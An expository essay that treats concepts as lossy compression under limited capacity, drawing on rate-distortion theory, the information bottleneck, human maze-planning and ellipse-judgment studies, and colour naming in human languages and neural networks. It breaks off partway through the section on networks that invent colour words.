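# Abstraction as compression under limited capacity, and what more computing power changes

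## Compression, distortion and the information bottleneck

An abstraction is a description that treats different situations as the same. The word "dog" covers a beagle asleep on a porch and a greyhound on a racetrack, and a weather map gives a single temperature for a whole city. Psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and physicists all study abstractions, and one explanation appears in each field. A mind or a machine has limited memory and computing power, so it discards most detail and keeps the most useful summaries. Cognitive scientists call a system resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time, memory and computation. On the resource-rational account, human concepts are the best summaries a human brain can manage within those limits.

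If people group things as they do because their capacity is limited, what would a learner with far more capacity than a human do? Capacity here means how much a learner can store, transmit or compute. The learner might keep categories about as coarse as human ones, because the world falls into those groups anyway or because finer ones would not help. It might adopt finer categories, with a hundred words where people use one. Or it might stop summarizing and work directly with the details. The mathematics of lossy compression, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded, gives conditions under which each answer holds.

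### Rate and distortion

Information theory measures knowledge in bits. Ruling out half of the possibilities, weighted by probability, gives one bit. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the average number of bits in the shortest exact record of it. Four equally likely colours have an entropy of 2 bits. If the colours have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy drops to 1.75 bits, because a code can give the most common colour the shortest name.

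The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits that knowing one of them gives about the other, on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after one learns Y. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) illustrates this with an urn of objects in four colours and four shapes. Someone draws an object and shows you a black-and-white photograph of it. If each shape comes in all four colours equally often, the photograph gives 0 bits about the colour. If the shape rules out two of the four colours, the photograph gives 1 bit, and if it rules out three, the photograph gives 2 bits, which fully determines the colour.

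Now let X be the thing itself and Z the representation that a learner keeps. The rate is I(X;Z), the number of bits the representation carries about the thing. The distortion is the average loss caused by acting on the representation instead of the original. To calculate it one needs a loss d(x,z) for every pairing of a thing with a representation. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, used a table of such costs, with an entry for each letter that a sender might transmit and each letter that might come out in its place. The rate-distortion function joins the two quantities:

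R(D) = the smallest I(X;Z) among all representations whose average loss is at most D

Shannon showed that if one can tolerate a loss of D, the source behaves like one that produces only R(D) bits. R(D) never rises as D grows, and it is convex, so each further reduction in loss of the same size takes at least as many bits as the one before. One can also fix the rate and find the lowest possible loss. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys models of decision-making that do this. In these models, behaviour gradually approaches the unconstrained optimum as the rate goes up. Work on how people plan routes through mazes is related to this family of models.

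Good compression differs from leaving things out, as a coin-tossing example shows. Suppose 100 tosses of a fair coin must be stored in 50 bits. Storing the first 50 tosses and guessing the rest gets 25 wrong on average. The best method gets about 11 wrong, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation*. It chooses a set of representative sequences small enough to number with 50 bits, then stores the number of one close to the actual sequence. That number depends on all 100 tosses but doesn't record any of them exactly. A concept works much more like this than like the first method, since "dog" roughly fits every dog.

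The best-known formula concerns a number that follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ², where the loss is the squared error:

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) if D is below σ², and 0 otherwise

With no bits, the best guess is the mean, and the average squared error is the variance. Each extra bit then cuts the squared error by a factor of four, roughly because it halves the interval in which the number must lie and so halves the typical error. Engineers call this the "6 dB per bit rule", and *Multiple-Description Lattice Vector Quantization* (2007) states that it also holds approximately for arbitrary sources. The MIT notes prove that, of all distributions with a given variance, the bell curve is the hardest to compress. Others need fewer bits, but the saving never exceeds a fixed amount that depends on how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

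Astronomers still use the formula to decide how much to store. Tohfa and McQuinn (2026), in *Two bits about lossy compression*, point out that cosmological simulations save each value as a 32-bit number, although numerical noise and uncertain astrophysics make accuracy better than one per cent pointless. The formula gives ½ log₂(10,000), or 6.6 bits, per value for a typical error of one per cent of the standard deviation. A map needs fewer because some spatial scales contribute very little to it. The best code for a Gaussian map gives no bits to components whose variance is smaller than the error allowed in them, and uses them for the others. This lowers the figure to 4.1 bits per pixel for maps of gravitational lensing, the bending of light by matter, and to 0.97 if a ten per cent error is acceptable.

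In this model, extra capacity sharpens the distinctions already present in a lower-capacity code and adds dimensions that were missing from it. A learner with more bits than a human might have categories that subdivide ours, as well as categories for features we do not register at all.

### Sixteen animals

A small example shows how a penalty on each bit stored determines the level of detail in a description. Suppose a learner meets sixteen animals equally often: four dogs, four cats, four birds and four snakes. It makes a record of each animal it meets and later has to identify the individual animal from the record alone. A correct answer has a distortion of 0, mistaking the animal for another of its kind has a distortion of 1, and mistaking it for one of a different kind has a distortion of 10.

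With no record, the learner can only guess an animal at random. In 16 guesses, it is on average right once, names another animal of the same kind three times and names one of a different kind 12 times. The expected loss is (3 × 1 + 12 × 10)/16, or 7.69. A record of the kind takes 2 bits. The learner then picks one of four animals and is wrong three times in four, with a loss of 1 each time, so the expected loss is 0.75. A record of the individual animal takes 4 bits and the loss is 0. The first two bits therefore reduce the expected loss by 6.94, and the last two by only 0.75.

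We can assign each bit a penalty, in the same units as the loss. The penalty might represent the brain tissue, disk space or word length that a bit takes up. A code's total loss is its expected loss plus the number of bits it uses times the penalty per bit.

| Price of a bit | No record (0 bits) | Kind (2 bits) | Animal (4 bits) | Best possible code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.69 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
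| 1 | 7.69 | 2.75 | 4.00 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 7.69 | 8.75 | 16.00 | 6.01 |

Among the first three codes, naming the kind is better than naming the animal when 0.75 plus twice the compression weight is less than four times the weight, so when the weight is above 0.375. It is better than keeping no record when 0.75 plus twice the weight is less than 7.69, so when the weight is below 3.47. The learner therefore says "Rex" when the weight is below 0.375 and "dog" when it is between 0.375 and 3.47.

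The price of a bit can fall about ninefold, from just under 3.47 to just over 0.375, without changing the learner's vocabulary. At every price, one of the three original codes also beats both intermediate codes: a 1-bit record that groups the kinds in pairs, which loses 5.375, and a 3-bit record that splits each kind into pairs, which loses 0.5. The levels worth having follow from the structure of the losses, which has a large step between kinds and a small one within them.

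If the loss from every mistake were ten times as large, the learner would behave exactly as if the penalty per bit were a tenth as large. It would then name individual animals at any penalty per bit below 3.75.

The last column of the table gives the lowest total that any code can reach. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, set out the general form of such a code:

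p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β d(x,z))

The probability of representing x by z is proportional to how often the code uses z overall, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the loss. The parameter β is the weight on accuracy relative to the number of bits used. If λ is the most extra loss worth accepting to save one bit, then a large β corresponds to a small λ. The exponential factor is 2 to the power of minus the loss divided by λ, so it halves each time the loss grows by λ.

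This code is probabilistic, which lets it reach a lower total than the other three. When each bit adds 0.375 to the total, naming the kind and naming the animal tie at 1.5. The best code then gives the right animal 68 per cent of the time and each of the other three in its kind about 11 per cent of the time, and it almost never gives an animal of another kind. It carries 2.59 bits and has a loss of 0.32, for a total of 1.29. As the amount added per bit falls, the three wrong animals gradually drop out, so the code never switches abruptly from "dog" to "Rex". But the learner can reach these lower totals only by encoding long runs of animals together, as with the coin tosses. A learner that has to label one animal at a time will be nearer to the three simple codes, with their abrupt switches.

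### Letting a second variable decide what matters

The losses of 1 and 10 were chosen arbitrarily, and this is the main weakness of rate-distortion theory as an account of concepts, because choosing the losses already determines the categories. Tishby and colleagues wrote that "an arbitrary choice of the distortion function is in fact an arbitrary feature selection." Their example is speech. A transcript carries orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave but preserves all the words. However, it omits the details of the voice that a listener would use to identify the speaker.

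Their remedy, the information bottleneck, replaces the table of losses with a second variable Y, the thing one wants to know about. It might be the words, or the speaker's identity. The method looks for the representation Z of X that makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is the complexity of the code, the number of bits it uses to describe its input. The second term contains its accuracy, the number of bits it keeps about Y, which *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls relevance. Since Z comes from X alone, it cannot hold more information about Y than X does, as *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains in its review of the method.

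At β = 0 only complexity counts, and the best code merges everything into one category. That code remains optimal for any β up to 1. A code never contains more bits of information about Y than about X, so the whole expression is at least zero, and a single category already achieves zero. As β grows without limit, the code becomes just detailed enough to keep all the information X has about Y.

The best code has the same exponential form as before. The difference is that the loss is no longer something a person has to supply:

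p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D_KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])

The symbol D_KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares what x and the category z each imply about Y, so two things belong together to the extent that they support the same predictions. Tishby and colleagues stress that they derived this measure from the minimisation rather than assuming it. An iterative procedure finds the code by starting with some grouping, working out what each group predicts, reassigning every item according to those predictions, and repeating. Optimising the groups and their meanings together does not in general have a unique solution, so two learners with the same β could settle on different categories.

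This method gives quite different results for the sixteen animals. If the learner only cares whether it has met a dog or a snake, Y is the kind of animal. Two dogs then give identical predictions, so the divergence between them is zero and the code never separates them. The code has four categories whether β is just above 1 or a million. If Y is instead the animal's own name, the same procedure gives sixteen.

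A more capable learner has the clearest reason to keep coarse categories when they preserve all the information about Y. Statisticians call a summary that does this a sufficient statistic, and if a coarse one exists, extra bits don't improve predictions of Y. *To Compress or Not to Compress* notes that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. Real dogs also differ in ways that matter at least slightly for predicting almost anything about them, such as how hard they bite or how long they live. A larger β then leads the learner to make further distinctions, each less useful than the last. A learner with one narrow purpose might therefore stop at human categories or even coarser ones, while a learner with many purposes would probably not.

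Researchers have also interpreted the layers of a neural network as a series of bottlenecks. Saxe and colleagues dispute this theory of deep learning because, according to *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023), they found that its supporting results were specific to one setup.

### Bits, computing steps and observations

In general, a learner is predicted to form finer categories, or at least no coarser ones, when the penalty on each bit falls. The bell-curve formula shows how quickly this happens. The total to minimize is the squared error D plus the penalty per bit times ½ log₂(σ²/D), and it is lowest when D is about 0.72 times the penalty. The best squared error therefore shrinks in proportion to the penalty. Cutting the penalty fourfold adds exactly one bit, and cutting it a hundredfold gives only about ten times as many distinguishable values.

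Whether the learner reaches the third answer, and works without summaries, depends on the source. Pinkard and Waller point out that for a discrete source the loss reaches zero once the rate equals the entropy. For the animals that happens at 4 bits, when every animal has its own name. For a continuous source the loss only approaches zero, because an exact real number would take infinitely many bits. A learner that measures temperatures or distances still rounds them, however much memory it has.

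The theory measures capacity in bits, which count only what a learner stores or transmits, and the limits on storage and transmission can differ. If a machine has a vast memory but must report to people in short sentences, then under the theory, it uses fine categories for what it remembers and coarse ones for what it reports.

Computing steps are a separate limit, which rate-distortion theory does not account for. The product of two large primes contains all the information needed to identify them, yet finding them can take an impractical amount of computation. Pinkard and Waller give a simpler example. If every colour in a record is swapped for another by a fixed one-to-one scheme, no information is lost, but anyone who reads the record without undoing the swap gets the colours wrong. A learner with few computing steps may therefore need a category that makes the useful fact easy to extract,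 even when it has ample room for the raw data.

A learner can, to some extent, use more computation to reduce the storage it needs. Tohfa and McQuinn trained a neural network to predict each pixel of a lensing map from the pixels already decoded. At one per cent error, it needed 3.58 bits per pixel, compared with 4.14 for the Gaussian code. Structural compression takes this trade further by finding a short rule from which the details can be recomputed, as a neural network can do with clock arithmetic.

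A learner is also limited by its observations, and neither memory nor computation can make up for data it never had. Under the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no operation on a signal can increase the information it contains about its source. For the bottleneck method, Tishby and colleagues assume that the joint distribution of X and Y is known, and they say in a footnote that obtaining a good enough sample of it is beyond the scope of their paper.

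Arumugam and colleagues study a learner that acts in an unknown environment over a series of episodes. To identify the environment exactly, the learner would have to extract as many bits from experience as the environment's entropy. It can instead aim at a simplified model that takes only R(D) bits to learn, where D measures how far the model misjudges the value of actions. Their upper bound on the learner's total shortfall, compared with always acting optimally, has two parts. The first comes from learning and grows with the square root of the product of R(D) and the number of episodes. The second comes from settling for a simplification and grows with the number of episodes times the square root of D. When there are few episodes, a coarse model makes the bound smaller. As episodes accumulate, the second part dominates and a finer model makes the bound smaller. Because this is only an upper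 bound, it does not prove that a coarse model is the better choice early on. But it does give a reason for coarse categories that doesn't depend on the size of the learner's memory, so more memory would not remove it.

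## People planning routes through mazes

To test whether people summarize in the way the theory predicts, psychologists need a task in which they can calculate what each detail is worth and find out who kept it. Planning a route through a maze is one such task. The method they apply to it is resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and other cognitive scientists developed. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues (2018), in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, describe it as an optimization problem. The researcher lists the strategies that a given kind of mind could carry out, scores each one under limited time and costly computation, and takes the winner as the prediction:

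best strategy = the one with the largest (expected utility − cost of thinking)

Utility measures how good an outcome is, so it corresponds to the loss in rate-distortion theory with the sign reversed. Classical decision theory maximizes expected utility alone.

### Which obstacles people keep in mind

Ho, Abel and colleagues applied this reasoning to mazes on an 11-by-11 grid in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021; published in *Nature* in 2022). Every maze had a black cross of walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles around it. Participants used the arrow keys to move a circle to a goal. The start, goal and obstacles changed from maze to maze, so each route needed a new plan.

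In the model, the planner first picks a simplified map that contains some of the obstacles and omits the rest. Ho and colleagues call this map a construal. The planner finds the shortest route on the simplified map, and the model then scores that plan in the real maze:

value of a map = utility of the plan made with it − number of obstacles on it

Each move has a utility of −1 until the circle reaches the goal, so an extra obstacle on the map carries the same penalty as an extra move.

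Leaving an obstacle off the map can make routes look shorter than they are, but never longer. So if a plan made on a simplified map never runs into a missing obstacle, its route is as short as the best real one. If it does run into one, the planner in the model doesn't learn from the collision. When the plan allows two equally good moves at that point, the planner picks between them at random and wastes about one move on average before getting past. When the plan allows only one move, the planner pushes against the obstacle for ever. The model discounts each successive move by one per cent, so being stuck scores −100.

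Suppose a maze has seven obstacles and its shortest route takes 12 moves. A plan gets stuck if it omits any of three particular obstacles, and the other four never affect it. A plan made with those three on the map scores −11.4, and one made with an empty map scores −100. If each obstacle on the map subtracts a fixed penalty from the score, the map with only those three is best for any penalty above zero and below about 29.5. With no penalty, all 16 maps that contain the three obstacles tie, so the planner has no reason to add or omit the other four.

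Ho and colleagues used several measures of what people had kept. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes. After each maze, they saw every obstacle highlighted in turn and answered the question "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" on an eight-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. Awareness rose by 0.133 for each standard deviation increase in the probability the model gave to an obstacle being on the map.

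People's reports about their own awareness are weak evidence, so a later experiment tested memory directly. Participants saw a green obstacle and a yellow one and chose which one had been in the maze. The odds of a correct answer nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction. The four mazes included obstacles that affect the choice of route but lie far from the best path. People who only remember what they pass would forget these obstacles.

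Ho and colleagues ran two control groups because people might remember some obstacles from how they look or from the moves they make, rather than from planning. One group saw the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other collected breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path, making the same moves without planning them. The model still predicted the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for what both control groups remembered. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, and the model predicted which ones people uncovered and for how long.

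The accuracy of the predictions varied widely. An extended model, in which planners can revise the map as they go, had four noise settings fitted to each measure. It accounted for 87 per cent of the variation between obstacles in recall accuracy in the four special mazes, 53 per cent in awareness in the initial experiment, and 30 per cent in the time spent uncovering obstacles in the mazes from that experiment.

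Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten rival predictors, including two kinds of step-by-step search and an obstacle's distance from the goal. They removed each predictor in turn and measured how much worse the fit became using AIC, a standard score for comparing models. For recall accuracy in the special mazes, removing the simplified map worsened the score by 112, while removing the next most useful predictor worsened it by 6. In the initial experiment, removing an obstacle's distance from the participant's path worsened the score by 1,080, while removing the simplified map worsened it by 499. People evidently notice the obstacles they pass as well as those they need for the plan.

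This model penalizes a map only for its size and ignores the computation needed to find it. Ho and colleagues found the best map by having a computer try all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles and plan a route with each, which takes far more computation than planning once with the whole maze. They say that people need not choose their maps this way. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a procedure that needs less computation. The planner starts to simulate a route, looks at the part of the scene the simulation is about to reach, and adds an object to the map only when it turns out to matter. Their model predicts outcomes well although it stores only a small subset of the objects.

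### Groups that split as information gets cheaper

An obstacle is either on the map or off it. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, give a more general account, in which an agent sees a situation W, chooses an action A and pays for every bit that connects the two. It maximizes:

expected utility − (1/β) × I(W;A)

The best policy again has the exponential form of the optimal code. When β is close to zero, the agent responds the same way to every situation, so I(W;A) is zero. As β grows, the agent sorts situations into groups, responds the same way within each group, and splits the groups until each situation gets its own best action.

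The penalty on information can also represent limits on computation. Suppose the agent decides by drawing actions at random from its usual mix until one is good enough. Genewein and colleagues show that it needs, on average, at least 2 raised to the number of bits by which its decision departs from that mix. A decision that departs by 10 bits needs at least 1,024 draws on average.

In one simulation, Genewein and colleagues modelled a shop's recommendation system, which sees what a customer has bought and recommends something else. Recommending the ideal companion, such as cream for strawberries, has a utility of 3. The best-selling item in the same category, such as fruit, has a utility of 2.2, and the best-selling item in the wider department, such as food and cooking, has a utility of 1.6. When β was zero, the system had one policy for all purchases. As β rose, it distinguished broad groups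 of purchases, then narrower ones, and finally individual items. These changes were sudden. Between them, the system kept the same set of recommendations and only became less random in choosing among them.

The electrical department shows why the levels appear in this order. It has two categories with three items in each. Telling the categories apart takes 1 bit and adds 0.6 to the utility. Telling apart the items within a category takes another 1.58 bits and adds 0.8, or about 0.5 per bit. Categories are therefore the best level when the minimum gain required per bit is between 0.5 and 0.6. In the policy Genewein and colleagues show for β = 1.3, where the required gain is 0.53 per bit, the system recommends the category's best-selling item for all but three purchases.

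The system stops at categories only within a narrow range of penalties on information. In the example of the sixteen animals, the penalty could fall ninefold before the learner moved on from kinds to individuals. The width of the range depends on the utilities. Genewein and colleagues chose theirs by hand, so the simulation doesn't show that a real shop has such levels.

### Judging ellipses at different speeds

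Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, tested the account on eleven people, including the lead author. Participants watched a half-second video in which some dots moved along the outline of an invisible ellipse while many others moved at random. They then reported how round the ellipse was by pressing a button in one of three rows. The top row divided the scale of roundness into twelve intervals, and a correct answer there earned 1 point. The middle row had six intervals and earned 0.8 points, and the bottom row had three and earned 0.6. Someone who could narrow the ellipse down only to two neighbouring intervals in the top row would average 0.5 points by guessing between them, but would earn 0.8 by pressing the middle button that covered both.

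The researchers varied the limits by using more random dots and fewer that followed the ellipse, and by allowing either 5 seconds or 450 milliseconds for the answer. Each participant completed 600 trials under each of the six combinations. A simple program identified every ellipse correctly, even in the hardest videos, so the videos contained enough information and the limit was how much of it people could extract. A viewer without that limit would always use the top row.

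When the task became harder, people moved to the coarser rows, as the theory predicts, but not optimally. Lindig-León and colleagues calculated the highest score each person could have reached with the number of bits their answers carried about the ellipses. On average, people got about 70 per cent of the way from the best score possible with no information to that maximum. They also used all three rows at once, while the optimal policy never uses more than two neighbouring ones.

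They were much closer to the theory in their use of additional information. Each extra bit earned them 0.22 points, compared with 0.21 under the optimal policy. Most of this figure comes from how the task awards points, since each finer row halves the intervals, which takes one more bit, and is worth 0.2 points more.

### What a larger budget would change

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that three limits shape human thinking. People have little time to learn, one brain to compute with, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. A machine without these limits should think differently. His main example is the subgoal. Early artificial intelligence researchers treated dividing a long problem into intermediate goals as a basic part of intelligence. Griffiths attributes it to limited computation, because a planner with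 enough computing power can plan all the way to the end. He mentions that experts at the board game Go found some moves by computer programs alien because they could not identify a goal behind them. A move that slightly raises the chance of winning many steps later need not serve any subgoal.

Another example is the Rubik's cube. Computers have established that any position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit into a short booklet and have stages such as completing one side. They accept about 30 extra moves so that they can remember and carry out the method.

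The limits on time and communication lead to similar predictions. A person learns from far less than a million hours of experience, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text, which Griffiths estimates would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. People therefore need strong prior assumptions to learn from few examples, and language and teaching to pass on what they learn. Machines that can copy data directly might not need these. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people more where they face the same constraints, for instance when they must adapt quickly to an individual user.

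His argument applies better to subgoals than to the obstacles in a maze. Extra computing power can remove the need for a subgoal, but an irrelevant obstacle stays irrelevant, so even a planner with a huge memory gains nothing by adding it to a map for a single journey. The map's contents depend more on the task than on the planner's capacity. A map that had to serve every possible start and goal would need nearly all of the obstacles.

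A second simulation by Genewein and colleagues varies the budget and holds the task fixed. The agent is an animal that meets others of nine sizes: three small, three medium and three large. It can eat the small and medium ones but must flee from the large ones. Special hunting patterns are worth using only on particular small animals. The simulation penalizes the agent separately for the processing it uses to perceive an animal and to choose an action.

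When information processing is only lightly penalized, both in perception and in choosing an action, the agent's perception carries about 2 bits. It tells the three small animals apart but puts all medium animals in one group and all large ones in another. Telling all nine sizes apart would take 3.17 bits if they were equally common, and the extra bit or so would not improve any decision. When the penalty on choosing an action rises, the agent stops distinguishing small from medium animals, although the penalty on perception has not changed. When the penalty on perception rises instead, the agent uses its few bits to tell large animals from all the others. In both cases it still distinguishes predators from prey. Genewein and colleagues caution that they have no proof that their procedure finds the best solution.

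In this example a larger budget adds distinctions and keeps the old ones, but that isn't a general rule. Suppose a learner must describe numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, labeling each number separately to minimize squared error. With two labels, the best boundary is at one half. With three, the best boundaries are at one third and two thirds, and the boundary at one half disappears. A larger budget refines the categories when the utilities have clear steps, as between predator and prey, but can rearrange them when the utilities change smoothly. The ellipse experiment could not show such a rearrangement because each button in a coarser row covered a whole number of buttons in the row above.

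The details people keep also depend on how attention works. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reanalyses the data from Ho's mazes and adds an eye-tracking experiment. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were aware of the obstacles closest to it, even after the analysis accounted for the predictions of Ho's model. People's maps therefore tended to include irrelevant obstacles next to relevant ones. This suggests that attention works like a spotlight that covers a whole region and cannot pick out scattered objects. People came closer to the optimal map when the relevant obstacles all lay on one side of the screen. A planner without a spotlight could omit the irrelevant neighbours, so its map might contain fewer obstacles than a human's.

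### Can a cost function fit any behaviour?

One objection to resource-rational analysis is that no behaviour could disprove it. Whether someone remembers two obstacles or six, the researcher can explain the number by adjusting how much effort memory is assumed to take for that person. If someone remembers an irrelevant obstacle, the researcher can add a penalty for ignoring it. Any behaviour is optimal under some cost function, such as one that gives that behaviour no penalty and every other behaviour a huge one. The claim that people make the best use of their limited capacity is therefore empty unless something other than the behaviour determines the cost function.

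Ho and colleagues met part of this objection by fixing the cost at one move per obstacle and registering their predictions before they collected the data. They also chose mazes in which rival explanations predict different results. They later loosened the model by fitting the noise settings and adding biases, such as a preference for the edges of the maze. The fit improved, as it generally does with more adjustable parts, and the objection is stronger against these versions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses this flexibility to infer a person's biases, such as a tendency to ignore ice, from their behaviour. Such estimates explain something only if they predict what the same person does in a new situation.

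A stronger test is to change the environment while holding the effort required for planning fixed. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Callaway and colleagues found that their model predicted how people's planning strategies would change with the structure of the environment. They also found that best-first search, a shortcut that always explores the most promising option next, is close to optimal only in some circumstances.

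Lindig-León and colleagues changed the model in several ways to try to explain why people fell short of the optimum in the ellipse task. One version assumed that people had fixed habits instead of habits adapted to each condition. Its predicted scores were closer to the real ones, but it predicted that people would leave the bottom row only after mastering it, and they left much earlier. Changing the value that people were assumed to place on the points reduced their estimated efficiency to about 60 per cent. Giving some credit for near misses accounted for errors close to the right answer, but predicted too much use of the finer rows. The theory thus rules out some behaviour, though none of these versions explains the whole shortfall.

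Researchers can also study planning under an outside limit, such as a clock. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) analysed a large set of online games. Players thought for longer when they had more time left, especially in positions where thinking was more valuable, and the extra time led to better moves when a better move existed.

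In *Overhang Tower* (2026), participants built a structure that had to extend as far sideways as possible without falling. Under time pressure, they planned fewer steps ahead. They also seemed to change their method as the structure became more complex: a model that simulates the physics best matched their early choices, and a neural network that judges stability from appearance best matched their later ones. If people switch methods when resources run short, a penalty on computation estimated under one resource limit may not predict well what a learner with far more resources would do.

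## Colour names in human languages and in communicating neural networks

A word has to serve at least two people, whereas a simplified map of a maze only has to serve the person planning with it. A listener who hears "blue" learns the general colour but not the exact shade the speaker had in mind. Colours are useful for studying this limit because they vary continuously, so the colours themselves don't determine how many names a language should have. Linguists have recorded how speakers of more than a hundred languages name the same set of colours. Computer scientists have also trained neural networks to invent colour words, which lets them vary the kind of message, the size of the network or the number of listeners while keeping everything else fixed.

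### The World Color Survey

For the World Color Survey, native speakers of 110 languages of nonindustrialized societies named 330 coloured chips. The chips form a grid of evenly spaced hues and lightnesses, each at the highest saturation available. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) added data from English and tested whether all these vocabularies are efficient under the information bottleneck, which minimizes a code's complexity minus β times its accuracy.

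In their model, a speaker sees a chip and forms a slightly blurred impression of it, called a meaning. Each meaning is a bell curve in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. The curve peaks at the chip and has a variance of 64, so its standard deviation is 8 units, about the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. The speaker then picks a word with probabilities taken from the survey. If seven in ten people surveyed gave a chip a certain name, the model's speaker uses that name 70 per cent of the time. The listener knows these probabilities and averages all the meanings the word might stand for, weighted by how likely each one is.

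Complexity here is I(M;W), where M is the speaker's meaning and W is the word, and accuracy is I(W;U), where U is the colour itself. Accuracy determines how far the listener's belief ends up from the speaker's:

average divergence between the two beliefs = I(M;U) − I(W;U)

The first term on the right depends on how blurred the speaker's impressions are, not on the vocabulary, so a language can bring the beliefs closer together only by raising its accuracy.

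A language with one word for all colours would have a complexity of 0 bits. Two equally common words with a sharp boundary between them would give 1 bit, and a separate name for each of the 330 chips would give 8.4 bits if people mentioned every chip equally often. *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) puts the languages of the survey between 0.84 and 2.65 bits. About six equally common words with sharp boundaries would give the upper figure.

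Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity and compared languages with that limit. They left 15 languages out of the numerical evaluation because some chips had too few responses. All the others came close to the limit. The best-fitting value of β averaged 1.03 across languages, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

On the optimal curve, an extra bit of complexity adds 1/β bits of accuracy, so at β = 1.03 the next bit would add 0.97 bits. The gain is this large because coarse words mark differences much larger than the blur in a speaker's impression, so almost everything such a word conveys about the impression, it also conveys about the colour. Added complexity is wasted only when categories shrink towards the size of the blur. The categories in human languages are much coarser than that, which puts languages on the steepest part of the curve.

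Very small changes in β also change the best vocabulary. When β is between about 1.026 and 1.033, the theory predicts a blue category that speakers do not yet agree on, and at slightly higher values the category is well established. Colour space has no large step in the losses like the one between kinds in the sixteen-animal example. If a limit on bits keeps colour vocabularies small, relaxing it a little should be enough to produce new words.

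Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether real colour vocabularies lie closer to the limit than similar vocabularies with different boundaries. They shifted each language's names round the circle of hues, which gave 39 variants per language with the same pattern of categories in different places. In 93 per cent of the languages the real vocabulary came closer to the limit than all 39 variants, and in the rest it came closer than most of them. The position of the boundaries therefore matters as well as their number. The chips fill colour space unevenly, with yellow especially prominent, and the real boundaries suit this shape better than shifted ones do.

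The theory also accounts for disagreement among speakers. An earlier model by Regier, Kemp and Kay measured complexity by the number of words and predicted sharp boundaries between categories. In the bottleneck model, boundaries are gradual and new categories emerge gradually. As β rises, the best code splits into more categories in roughly the order that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969: dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. Culina, a language of Peru and Brazil, fits a point just after green appears, because it has a green category that is not the most common name for any colour chip. Agarabi and Dyimini both have six major categories, but speakers of Dyimini agree on the blue one, while speakers of Agarabi mostly do not yet.

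The theory fits the simplest languages less well. It predicts that yellow should become a category before black, white and red, but the simplest languages in the survey have words for black, white and red and no dominant yellow. The model also requires an estimate of how often people mention each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived this from the naming data, which risks circularity, so they made the estimate from some of the languages and tested it on the others. They also tried assuming that people mention all chips equally often. The languages were still close to the limit, but the predicted categories resembled the real ones much less. The average dissimilarity rose from 0.18 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 means identical vocabularies and 1 means unrelated ones. The evidence that languages are efficient is therefore stronger than the evidence that the theory predicts their particular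 categories.

### Networks that invent colour words

A vocabulary with a name for every colour chip would also lie on the optimal curve, so efficiency alone doesn't explain why languages stay near its simple end. People may be unable to learn and remember hundreds of colour words. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of this kind in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, using neural networks whose size they could control.

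Two neural networks play a game in which the speaker receives a target colour chip and sends the listener one word from a vocabulary of 1,024. The listener then has to pick the target from two chips. Both networks learn only from whether the listener succeeds. The training does not reward a small vocabulary, and the speaker has enough words to give each of the 330 chips its own name.

Chaabouni and colleagues varied the difficulty by setting a minimum distance between the two chips, reasoning that societies differ in how finely they need to tell colours apart. The Tsimané, a nonindustrialized community, use colour words only to distinguish familiar artificial objects, while English speakers use them for objects of all kinds. The minimum was the 20th percentile of all distances between chips in the hardest game the networks could learn, and the 80th in the easiest. The researchers trained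 each version from 20 random starting points and analysed the 60 runs in which the listener was right at least 95 per cent of the time.

The networks' vocabularies were about as close to the theoretical limit as human ones. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, although distinguishing all the chips would take 8.4 bits. Harder games led to somewhat more complex vocabularies, but complexity rose gradually and stayed within the range of human languages.

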